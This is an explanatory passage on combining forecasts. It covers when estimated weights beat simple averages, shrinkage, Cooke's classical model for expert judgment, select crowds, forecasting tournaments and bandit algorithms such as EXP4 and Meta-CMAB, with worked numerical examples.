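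The shock also makes the record less informative, because it is part of every past error the program learns from. Under Elliott and Liao's formula, the added error rises from 0.545/*T* to 5.545/*T*, and the break-even point for Hana and Ivo rises from 120 cases to 1,220. Fay and Gus would need only about 13 cases to break even.

Elliott simulated three forecasters whose best weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. A program estimated the weights from 40 cases and kept updating them over the next 40. When the squared error shared by all three forecasters was 1, the simple average had 26 per cent more squared error than the average using estimated weights. When the shared squared error was 9, the simple average had only 2 per cent more, and at 16 it had slightly less. At every level of shared error, the estimated weights were close to the best ones on average.

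A standard statistical test still rejected equal weights in 36 per cent of the simulations at the level where the simple average was slightly more accurate. Evidence that forecasters deserve different weights is therefore not enough to show that estimated weights will predict better.

US economic data gave weaker evidence for the same pattern. Elliott combined three simple statistical models' forecasts of seven series, including economic growth and unemployment. Events a year away are usually harder to predict than events a quarter away, and in six of the seven series estimated weights did worse relative to the simple average a year ahead than a quarter ahead. For gross domestic product, the simple average's squared error was 0.2 per cent lower than that of estimated weights one quarter ahead and 12.7 per cent lower a year ahead. For unemployment, it was 14.1 per cent higher one quarter ahead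 and 2.6 per cent higher a year ahead. Only one of the 21 comparisons reached conventional statistical significance, so the pattern across series is more informative than any single figure.

### Evidence from economic surveys and elections

*Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters to compare the simple average of human experts' forecasts with many alternatives, including weights based on past performance, regression weights, averages that drop extreme forecasts, and weights shrunk towards a prior guess. The study simulated forecasting in real time, so each method was tested on outcomes that had not been used to set its weights.

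Few of the methods beat the simple average for economic growth or unemployment, but more did for inflation. Someone who tries many methods will probably find one that wins by luck, so the researchers applied a "reality check", a test that allows for the number of methods tried. After this correction, they warned against assuming that the improvements would last.

Elliott and Liao used US growth forecasts from 1968 to 2019 to form 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all made predictions for the same 40 or more quarters. Regression chooses the weights that best fit the cases it is given, so the estimated weights had to do at least as well as the simple average on those cases. On new cases, the simple average won in about half of the groups. The results also varied much more between groups on new cases, so a large gain in one group is weak evidence that another will see the same.

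Elections offer even less data, because the US elects a president only every four years. Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*, examined a Bayesian method that gives a forecast more weight the more probable it made past outcomes. They reanalysed and extended a published study that was meant to show the method's usefulness for US presidential elections, and found that it had 33 per cent more error than the simple average (31 per cent in an earlier conference abstract by Graefe). They also reviewed five studies of economic forecasting. The simple average was more accurate in four, and the Bayesian method's error was on average 5 per cent higher across all five.

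Proponents of the method accept that it needs plenty of data. Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2015) write in *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences* that the standard version performs well when there are many past cases, relatively few forecasts and little missing data, but that social science data generally do not meet these requirements.

Failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that equal weights are as good as estimated ones. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two forecasting models whose best weights were 0.25 and 0.75. They used half of each sample to estimate the weights and half to compare the result with a simple average. In samples of fewer than 1,000 cases, the standard test detected the advantage of unequal weights less than half the time, because random variation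 in the models' forecasts can hide the effect of different weights. A null result from a few dozen elections or quarters therefore can't rule out a useful gain from estimated weights, although it gives no reason to expect one.

### Shrinking weights towards equality

A program doesn't have to choose between its estimated weights and equal ones. It can use a mixture, a method called shrinkage:

new weight = *λ* × (1/*N*) + (1 − *λ*) × estimated weight

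Setting *λ* to 1 gives the simple average, and setting it to 0 leaves the estimated weights unchanged. Intermediate values reduce the random error in the weights but also give up some of the possible gain.

The ideal *λ* is the error added by estimating the weights, divided by the sum of that error and the possible gain from perfect weights. After 40 cases, estimation adds an expected 0.0136 to Hana and Ivo's squared error, and perfect weights would gain 0.0045 over the simple average, so the ideal *λ* is 0.0136/0.0181, or 0.75. If the program estimates Hana's weight at 0.62, shrinkage reduces it to 0.53. Shrinkage gives an average squared error of 0.549, compared with 0.559 for the raw estimated weights and 0.550 for the simple average. For Fay and Gus, the ideal *λ* after 40 cases is only 0.04, so the program should leave their weights almost unchanged.

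Shrinkage helps most when estimating the weights adds about as much error as the best weights would remove. At 120 cases, where Hana and Ivo's estimated weights only match the simple average, an even mixture of the two removes half of the remaining excess error. If estimation adds much more error than the best weights would remove, ideal shrinkage does little better than the simple average, and if it adds much less, ideal shrinkage does little better than the estimated weights. Elliott therefore expects shrinkage to improve little on the simple average when a large shared error dominates.

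In practice, nobody knows the possible gain, so the program has to estimate *λ* too. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, do this in two stages. They calculate optimal weights on one set of past data, then choose the *λ* that would have minimised squared error in a later set. The second stage estimates only one number, however many forecasts there are. *λ* tends to be closer to 1 when the row totals in the forecasts' table of squared errors and covariances are closer to equal.

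Feng and colleagues tested shrinkage on 13 predictors of how much US shares would earn above Treasury bills, using data from 1996 to 2019. For returns one month ahead, shrinkage beat a forecast based on the historical average return however they divided the data, with up to 5.41 per cent less squared error. It did so even when the simple average and the optimal weights each did worse than the historical average. No method was consistently best at three or six months. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the optimal weights that corrected for bias or relied on more recent data did best. When the researchers extended the data to December 2024, shrinkage still did best at one month, but its gains were smaller.

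These results appear to conflict with Elliott's, in which estimated weights did worse at longer ranges. But Feng and colleagues predicted the average return over the whole period. Averaging over 12 or 24 months cancels some of the noise in monthly returns, so the longer target may have been more predictable. If so, both sets of results suggest that estimated weights do better when less of the outcome is unpredictable.

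A poorly chosen *λ* can discard a real gain. Elliott and Liao simulated seven equally accurate forecasters with 100 past cases and compared several methods. When the best weights were never negative, shrinkage had a squared error of 1.426, compared with 1.427 for the simple average and 1.495 for regression weights. When the best weights could be negative, weighting could improve accuracy more, and regression weights had the lowest error of the three, 1.398. Shrinkage stayed too close to the simple average, with an error of 1.464 compared with the average's 1.469.

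### Estimating less

Another way to reduce estimation error is to ignore covariances and weight each forecaster in inverse proportion to past squared error, as Smith and Wallis recommend. Suppose two equally accurate forecasters have normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.8. After 40 cases, a weight estimated by regression typically differs from the correct weight of one half by about 0.24, compared with about 0.05 for a weight based only on squared errors. However, this simpler method cannot detect a large group of forecasters who repeat each other's mistakes.

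For such groups, Elliott and Liao suggest instead taking the simple average of whichever subset has the best record. In a simulated group of eight with two independent forecasters and six near-copies, this gave a squared error of 1.530, compared with 1.614 for regression weights and 1.735 for the simple average of everyone. Subset averaging was less useful without near-copies. For the seven forecasters whose best weights were never negative, its squared error was 1.464, worse than the simple average's 1.427, because a subset can have the best record by luck.

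The right method also depends on the goal of combining. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish combining for adaptation, which aims to match the best single forecast, from combining for improvement, which aims to beat all of them. Using a method designed for one goal when the data suit the other can itself produce the puzzle. They propose including the simple average among the candidate forecasts, so that the method can favor it when more elaborate combinations have poor records. This largely avoids the added error from estimating weights that bring no benefit.

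When the experts are statistical models, a researcher can also change the models. Researchers usually fit each model separately and then estimate the weights. Frazier and colleagues instead fit the models and weights together, so that each model is as useful as possible to the combination. This eliminated the puzzle in their example with daily US share returns. The method can't be used with a panel of people, because the program can't change their judgments.

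Even a sophisticated learned combination may have little room to improve on equal weights. *The Simulacrum* (2026) tested a neural network that combines two families of forecasting methods on a large public archive of time series. The network was more accurate than the best earlier models on almost all datasets, but it beat an equal-weight average of two neural forecasters, one for each family, in only about 49 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

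## When do track records justify giving some people more weight?

A track record justifies unequal weights when it is long and relevant enough to show who will do better on new questions, and when people's accuracy differs by more than the error in measuring it. Researchers disagree about how often panels of specialists meet those conditions. The best evidence for unequal weights comes from panels whose members state how uncertain they are about a quantity, such as next year's rainfall. The evidence is weaker for single best guesses and for the probabilities of events.

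### How the classical model sets weights

The best-known method for weighting experts is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to estimate volcanic hazards on Montserrat, food-borne disease for the World Health Organization and the contribution of ice sheets to sea-level rise. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer test questions from their field, called seed questions. The analyst knows the true answers to these, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not.

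For every question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has only a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value that it has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers to the test questions should fall into the bins in about those proportions. To measure the mismatch, the analyst calculates

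*T* = 2*M* Σₖ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

where *M* is the number of test questions, *s*ₖ is the share of true answers that fell into bin *k*, and *p*ₖ is that bin's stated probability. The calibration score is the chance that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would get a *T* at least this large, assuming that the questions are independent. Higher scores are better.

| True answers in each bin, out of 10 | Calibration score |
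|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

In the last row, six of the ten true answers lie outside ranges that should have contained about nine. The gap between 0.83 and 0.39 means much less. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions. One scored 0.83. The other scored 0.39 because four of that expert's medians were exactly right, and the rule counts an exact hit as falling below the median. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good.

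An expert could be well calibrated just by giving very wide ranges, so the model also uses an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The score for each question is Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ), where *r*ₖ is the fraction of the plausible range of answers that bin *k* covers. If the answer is a percentage between 0 and 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15, and one who gives 20, 50 and 80 gets 0.23.

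An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. If the three experts in the table have information scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5, the products are 0.415, 0.39 and 0.005, which give weights of about 51, 48 and 1 per cent. The third expert gives by far the narrowest ranges, but they add almost nothing to that expert's weight.

Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The program chooses the cutoff by trying different values and scoring each resulting combination on the test questions as if it were another expert. It keeps the cutoff whose combination has the highest product of calibration and information. In the example, a cutoff of 0.05 removes the least calibrated expert, and a cutoff of 0.5 leaves only the best calibrated one.

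Low calibration scores are common. Hanea and Nane report that 73 per cent of 322 experts in older studies scored below 0.05. Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 newer studies were statistically accurate (*Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*).

### Do the weights work on new questions?

In an early comparison, the classical model beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). But the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, and they measured success with the same formula that determines the weights.

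Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 later studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. They first compared the accuracy of two ways of producing a single best guess. The benchmark was the simple average of the experts' medians. The alternative was to average the experts' probabilities across the whole range of answers and take the median of the combined distribution.

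Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges and averaging their probabilities can give very different answers when experts disagree. If one expert gives a 90 per cent range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints produces a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both experts' answers possible. In a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of the combined distribution was close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted equally.

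Across the studies, the benchmark's typical error was 1.65 times that of performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times that of equally weighted ones. Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 65 and 46 per cent, but the reductions in error are 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from combining distributions instead of medians. Equally weighted distributions had only about 13 per cent more error than performance-weighted ones. That figure appears to come from questions also used to set the weights, so the gain from performance weighting is probably smaller on new questions.

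The researchers also tested the weights on questions they had not used to set them. In each study, they set the weights using about 80 per cent of the test questions, compared them with equal weights on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. With ten questions, there are 45 splits, each leaving two questions for the comparison. Performance weights had a higher average score (calibration multiplied by information) than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their score was typically 1.63 times as high.

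This advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. Performance weights therefore better suit someone who needs a narrow range and can accept a slightly less reliable one.

The weights can also be unstable. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split. Seven of them had a weight of 0 in some splits and 1 in others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their test supports the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

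Researchers tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling each question's answers among the panel's members 1,000 times per study, so that each scrambled "expert" had a mixture of several people's answers. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average calibration score would exceed the median for its scrambled versions in about half of the studies, but it did so in 42 of the 49. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

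Cooke and colleagues argue that this result also refutes the view that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow, because even when experts really differ, a simple average can be more accurate than one with estimated weights, as in Elliott's simulations.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels of at least ten experts each and found that averaging their medians was barely better than picking an expert at random. Larger panels did not have smaller errors. Cooke concludes that people who want better forecasts should look for better experts rather than bigger crowds. The paper also reports that, in the 49 earlier studies, the average error was 3.8 times the true value with equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times with performance-weighted ones. However, a few enormous misses can dominate such averages. Cooke shows that these averages keep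 growing as more forecasts are included, so they are a poor guide to the typical benefit of weighting.

### Can test questions measure expertise?

Bolger and Rowe started a debate in the journal *Risk Analysis* by criticising the classical model. They argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is so difficult to construct a reliable and valid measure of what people know about a subject. In their rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), they insist that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful.

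A measure is reliable if people would get similar scores on another set of questions. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), two critics consider ten test questions too few and suggest that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, while Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

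Even 15 questions can contain less evidence than they seem to, because test questions often have something in common. If an unexpected drought reduces harvests in several regions, an expert may miss several questions for a single reason. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the usual calibration score then makes good experts look bad. In simulations, a test that should have rejected 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68 per cent. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions in three real studies held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. When Calleo assumed moderate dependence between questions, more than 5 per cent of the total weight moved between experts in 29 to 44 per cent of 45 published studies.

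A measure is valid for this purpose if it predicts performance on the questions of interest. Someone who accurately estimates the number of Salmonella cases last year may not be good at forecasting cases in 2030. Hanea and Nane recommend asking test questions in exactly the same format as the questions of interest, because skill at one task may not transfer to another. They cite two studies in which experts who did better at estimating single quantities tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

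Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that the critics' evaluation had not used extensive public data on experts' performance. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shared some of the critics' doubts about test questions but rejected their argument for giving policymakers a single representation of an uncertain quantity. Winkler (2015) also commented, in *Equal Versus Differential Weighting in Combining Forecasts*. According to Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Winkler and co-authors wrote in 2019 that sophisticated combinations can be more accurate than simple averages but are riskier, because they can fit chance patterns in past data as if they were real.

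Cooke's data answer part of the objection, since performance weights did well on held-out questions about quantities. But they provide little evidence about yes-or-no events, such as whether a headline is real. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, by Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, points out that the favourable evidence comes from continuous quantities and that measuring performance on event probabilities takes many more test questions. If a forecaster gives an event an 80 per cent chance, a single outcome reveals little about their skill.

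The same researchers therefore tried weights that need no test questions. They gave more weight to people who showed signs of good judgment, such as better reasoning, more engagement with the task or greater willingness to change their minds. On three datasets, most of these weighted combinations beat both the simple average and the median, although most of the methods performed very similarly.

### Contribution weights and select crowds

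Budescu and Chen proposed contribution weights, which score a person by how much worse the crowd does without them. We can try the method on the headline that five people rated earlier, which turned out to be real.

| Person removed | Simple average of the rest | Squared error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.476 | 0.275 | |
| Ana | 0.350 | 0.423 | +0.148 |
| Ben or Carla | 0.458 | 0.294 | +0.020 |
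| Dev | 0.545 | 0.207 | −0.068 |
| Eva | 0.570 | 0.185 | −0.090 |

A program averages each person's contribution to the group's accuracy over many past cases. People with a negative average get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their average contributions. Budescu and Chen tested the method on forecasts of current events by more than 1,200 people. It was more accurate than the simple average and than weighting people only by their own accuracy.

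Contribution scores are higher for people whose errors differ from everyone else's, and the program can compute them without estimating every covariance. But weighting people by these scores can overcorrect. In the earlier group of ten equally accurate people, eight were in one camp and two in the other. Removing one member of the large camp lowers the simple average's squared error from 0.112 to 0.109, so each of the eight has a slightly negative score. But dropping all eight raises the squared error to 0.20, because only the small camp is left.

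Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed a simpler method, the select crowd. It ranks people by past accuracy and takes the simple average of the top few people's judgments, typically five. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, they found that select crowds of five were accurate in a wide range of settings, whereas averaging everyone and following the best individual each did badly in some of them.

How much a select crowd helps depends on how much accuracy varies within the group. Suppose ten people make independent errors, five with a squared error of 0.1 and five with a squared error of 1. The average of the best five has a squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.055 for the average of all ten and 0.018 for the best possible weights. If the ten squared errors are evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1, the average of the best five has a squared error of 0.060, slightly worse than the 0.055 for the average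 of all ten.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a similar effect of uneven skill among language models. Equal averaging was competitive with Cooke's weights when every model was strong, but it became fragile when the group included noisy models.

The program also has to identify the best people correctly. In the uneven group, replacing just one of the best five with one of the worst raises the select crowd's squared error from 0.020 to 0.056, which eliminates its advantage over averaging everyone.

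In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman offer a test of whether a track record is long enough to trust a proposed set of weights. The test starts by assuming that the simple average is more accurate. It finds the most plausible biases, variances and correlations that would make this true, then calculates how surprising the observed record would be. Switching to the weights is justified only if the record is surprising enough. In simulations with short records, this test made fewer mistakes than cross-validation, the usual method of checking the weights on cases set aside.

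### What weights add in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide longer records than most expert panels. In the Good Judgment Project, thousands of people spent four years forecasting world events for a US intelligence research agency. One question in 2011 was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. Satopää and colleagues used these forecasts to study how different ways of combining forecasts improve accuracy.

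The BIN (bias, information and noise) model represents the evidence about an event as many signals that push the outcome towards yes or no. The event happens if the relevant signals add up to more than zero. Each forecaster picks up some relevant signals and some irrelevant ones. Information is the covariance between the forecaster's total and the true total, and noise is the rest of the variance in the forecaster's total. Bias is the average difference between the two totals, so it means a general tendency towards yes or no rather than group bias.

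Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before the outcome, noise reduction lowered the expected squared error by about 0.07, while increased bias and lost information raised it by about 0.02, for a net reduction of about 0.05.

The added bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Noise in a forecast near 1 can move it down much further than up, so the average ends up too close to one half. The researchers largely avoided this with a probit average, which converts probabilities to an unbounded scale, averages them, and converts the result back. For forecasts of 0.99 and 0.50, the simple average is 0.745 and the probit average is 0.88.

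Averaging can also waste information. Suppose three people start from even odds, each sees an independent piece of evidence, and each arrives at a probability of 0.7. Together, their evidence justifies a probability of about 0.93. But if the weights add up to one, any weighted average of the three forecasts is 0.7, no matter how good the forecasters' track records are.

Satopää and colleagues tested performance weights that depended on past accuracy and on how often people updated their forecasts. Compared with an unweighted probit average, these weights reduced bias somewhat and captured more information. But the formula kept the effect of accuracy small, giving someone with perfect past forecasts at most a third more weight for accuracy than someone who always answered 50 per cent.

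Recalibration brought larger improvements in bias and information. This method uses past outcomes to set how far to shift the group's average and how much to move it away from one half. For example, it might turn a combined forecast of 0.69 into 0.77. More complex methods that also used performance weights were about as accurate as recalibration alone, apart from a small gain in information. In long-range forecasts, recalibration sometimes added noise, probably because it had fitted chance patterns.

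The researchers tested each method on one question at a time after training it on all the others, including questions that resolved later. A program that had to learn during the tournament would have had less data.

In prediction markets, forecasters bet on outcomes, and the price serves as the combined probability. These markets also reduced bias and noise, and they added more information than any of the statistical methods, which cannot make people trade on what they know.

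Weights added little for the most skilled forecasters. At the end of each year, the project selected the most accurate 2 per cent as "superforecasters" and invited them to work together the following year. Averaging their forecasts was as accurate as using methods that learned from past performance, except shortly before an outcome. The project had already used track records to choose the group, so its members differed too little in skill for weights to help much. Teamwork probably also made weights less useful, because when people share information, their remaining disagreements are mostly noise, which averaging reduces.

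## How can weights be learned when only the chosen option's outcome is seen?

A program that receives only the outcome of the option it chose can still learn weights, as long as it sometimes tries options other than the one that looks best and accounts for the outcomes it missed. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem because every question eventually has a known answer, so the organisers can score every forecaster.

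Meta-MAB, EXP4 and Meta-CMAB all learn from bandit feedback. Meta-MAB scores only the expert it follows, EXP4 scores every expert after each choice, and Meta-CMAB fits a weighted sum of all the experts' advice to the rewards.

### Treating each expert as a slot machine

MAB stands for multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines. In Meta-MAB, each machine represents an expert. Playing a machine means choosing that expert's favourite option for one round, and the payout is that option's reward.

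Abels and colleagues run Meta-MAB with Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 in which the chance of following an expert equals the probability that this expert is the best, given the results so far. The program keeps two counts for each expert, *α* and *β*, which both start at 1. After following an expert, it adds the reward (between 0 and 1) to *α* and one minus the reward to *β*. The two counts define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each average reward is. In every round, the program draws a random number from each expert's curve and follows the expert with the highest number.

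Suppose the platform has followed Ana six times and received five rewards, so her counts are 6 and 2. It has followed Ben twice and received one reward, so his are 2 and 2. If they are the only experts, the program has about an 82 per cent chance of following Ana next and about an 18 per cent chance of following Ben. Ben still gets chances because two trials reveal little about him. As his record grows, his curve narrows, and the program will rarely follow him unless he proves better than Ana.

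Meta-MAB needs to consult only one expert per round, and its estimates of the experts are easy to read. But it ignores evidence about the experts it isn't following. If Ana and Carla both recommend a headline that turns out to be real, and the program was following Ana, Carla gets no credit. With 128 experts, the program needs at least 128 rounds to try everyone once.

### How EXP4 updates its weights

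EXP4 gives credit to everyone who recommended the chosen option. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues designed it in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) to work without any assumptions about where rewards come from, so its guarantees hold even if an adversary has fixed the rewards in advance to mislead the program.

Suppose three experts have equal weights. The first two recommend option A and the third recommends option B. Two-thirds of the weight is behind A, so the program chooses A with a probability of 2/3. Suppose it chooses A and receives a reward of 1. It divides this reward by the probability of the choice to get an estimated reward of 1/(2/3), or 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, it multiplies the first two experts' weights by e^(0.2 × 1.5), or about 1.35, and leaves the third expert's weight unchanged. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.365, 0.365 and 0.270.

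If the program had chosen B and received a reward of 1, the estimated reward would have been 3, and the third expert's weight would have risen to about 0.477. A success for B changes the weights more because the program chooses B less often.

To see why the division is necessary, suppose that the experts repeat this advice and that both options would pay 1 every time. All three experts are equally good. But with equal weights the program chooses A twice as often as B, so if it simply credited the rewards it saw, A's supporters would earn an average of 2/3 per round and B's only 1/3. The program would shift weight towards A's supporters, choose A more often and see even fewer of B's rewards. With the division, A's estimated reward is 1.5 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, and B's is 3 one-third of the time and 0 otherwise. Both average 1, which is correct. For any reward *x* and choice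 probability *p*,

*p* × (*x*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *x*

Statisticians call this importance weighting. Pollsters do something similar when they give extra weight to people from groups that rarely answer surveys.

The estimates are right on average, but individual ones can be far off. If an option has a reward of 1 and the program chooses it 1 per cent of the time, the estimated reward is 100 in the rounds when the program chooses it and 0 in all the others. A single lucky choice could then change the weights drastically. Auer and colleagues limit this by making the program choose completely at random in a small fraction of rounds, which keeps every option's probability of being chosen above a minimum. But the program then continues to choose bad options at random long after it has found the good ones.

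Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, removed the random choices and instead added a small constant to the probability in the division. Neu's version, EXP4-IX, works with losses instead of rewards. Suppose an option has a loss of 1, the program chooses it 1 per cent of the time, and the constant is 0.05. The estimated loss when the program chooses it falls from 100 to about 17, and the average estimate falls from 1 to 0.17. The program therefore underestimates the losses of options it rarely chooses, which gives it a reason to try them again. (IX stands for "implicit exploration".)

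Abels and colleagues compared Meta-CMAB mainly with EXP4-IX, but their pseudocode for EXP4-IX adds the constant when estimating rewards. This makes rarely chosen options look worse than they are, whereas Neu's version makes them look better, so Neu's guarantee doesn't automatically apply. The change may have disadvantaged EXP4-IX somewhat in their experiments.

### Following one expert or acting on the average

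If the three experts repeat their advice after the first update, EXP4 chooses A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. This is the same as picking one expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and following that expert's advice. A program that acted on the weighted average of the advice would choose A every time.

This difference limits how accurate EXP4 can be. Suppose three experts each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. EXP4 would be right 70 per cent of the time whichever expert it draws, while a majority vote would be right 78.4 per cent of the time. No fixed weights would let EXP4 match the majority vote, because its average reward is a weighted average of the experts' own rewards and can't exceed the best expert's.

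In the version that Abels and colleagues tested, the program also reduces each expert's advice to a favourite option, so an expert who rates two headlines 0.51 and 0.49 has the same influence as one who rates them 0.99 and 0.01.

The random draw makes the program explore and protects it against unlucky or hostile sequences of outcomes. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that for any rule that picks an expert without randomness, there is a sequence in which the rule fails in every round, even though the best of *K* experts fails in at most one round in *K*. Voting is less risky when the questions have yes-or-no answers and the program learns every answer, because a weighted majority vote can then keep its mistakes to little more than twice the best expert's, plus an amount that depends on the number of experts.

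### Running a regression on the advice

The C in Meta-CMAB stands for "contextual". In a contextual bandit problem, the learner has some information about the options before it chooses, as a doctor has a patient's medical record. Abels and colleagues use the experts' advice as that information. Each option comes with a list of numbers, one from each expert, and the program learns to predict the option's reward from it.

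They use ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. If *a* is the column of advice on the option chosen in a past round and *r* is the reward, the program calculates

*V* = *λI* + Σ *aa*ᵀ

*Y* = Σ *ra*

*w* = *V*⁻¹*Y*

where the sums cover all past rounds, *λ* is the size of the penalty, and *I* is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The estimated reward of a new option is the sum of the experts' advice multiplied by their weights *w*.

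Suppose there are two experts and the penalty is 1. In three rounds, the advice on the chosen option and the rewards were as follows.

| Round | First expert's advice | Second expert's advice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*V* then has 3 in both diagonal cells and 1 in the other two, and *Y* is (1, 0). The resulting weights are 0.375 for the first expert and −0.125 for the second. The second weight is negative because both options the second expert supported yielded no reward, including one that the first expert also supported. Without the penalty, the weights would be 0.667 and −0.333, which are large weights to infer from only three rounds.

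The penalty also helps when experts give similar advice. If two people always give identical advice, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the record equally well, so ordinary regression can't determine each person's weight. Ridge regression gives them equal weights.

This penalty pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the shrinkage that economic forecasters use pulls them towards equality. Abels and colleagues suggest that if all the experts are known to be better than random, the program could start as a simple average and learn from there. One way is to penalise each weight's distance from one half instead of from zero. In the example, the weights would then be 0.5 and 0, so the program would ignore the second expert's support but not yet count it against an option.

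### Choosing uncertain options to learn more

To decide when to explore, Meta-CMAB also measures how uncertain each estimate is. The variance of an estimate is proportional to

*a*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*a*

This number is large when the program has seen few similar patterns of advice. Suppose two experts both gave a rating of 1 to the chosen option in each of 20 rounds. The number is then 0.05 for another option that both rate 1, but 0.51 for an option that one rates 1 and the other rates 0. The past rounds show how options turn out when these experts agree, but not which expert to believe when they disagree. Abels and colleagues point out that an unusual disagreement may mean that an expert has learned something new, so such cases are worth exploring.

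The most successful version of Meta-CMAB in their experiments chooses the option with the highest variance if any option's variance is above a threshold. Otherwise, it chooses the option with the highest estimated reward. Suppose that after the three rounds in the table, the platform must choose between two options. Only the first expert supports option A, which has an estimated reward of 0.375 and a variance of 0.375. Both experts support option B, which has an estimated reward of 0.25 and a variance of 0.5. The program chooses B to learn more if the threshold is 0.4, and A if it is 0.6.

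This is the UCB version, named after the "upper confidence bound" methods it derives from. Abels and colleagues also tried two other versions. FALCON chooses at random, with a lower probability for options whose estimated rewards are further below the best one. It ignores which estimates are uncertain. ILTCB draws at random from a small collection of weight vectors, so its exploration comes from the variety in that collection.

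Meta-CMAB assumes that one fixed relationship connects advice to rewards, whichever option the program chooses, so it can estimate that relationship from the chosen options alone. If the relationship isn't a weighted sum, the regression will fit the kinds of options the program tends to choose and may be wrong about the rest. EXP4 instead divides rewards by choice probabilities, so it needs no such assumption, but it can't combine advice in the same way.

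### What the regret bounds promise

A regret bound is a guaranteed limit on a program's regret. Abels and colleagues list these bounds, without constant factors, for *T* rounds, *N* experts and *K* options.

| Algorithm | Cost of learning | Lasting loss compared with perfect choices |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-MAB | √(*TN* log *T*) | *ζT* |
| EXP4-IX | √(*KT* log *N*) | *ζT* |
| Meta-CMAB (UCB) | √(*NT* log *K*), times further logarithms | *ε*√*N* × *T* |
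| Meta-CMAB (FALCON) | √(*KT*(*N* + log *T*)) | *ε*√*K* × *T* |

The loss from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The lasting loss is the same in every round. It depends on *ζ*, the largest error that the best single expert makes on any option, for Meta-MAB and EXP4-IX, and on *ε*, the largest error of the best weighted sum, for Meta-CMAB. If the benchmark is the best single expert instead of perfection, Meta-MAB and EXP4-IX have no lasting loss.

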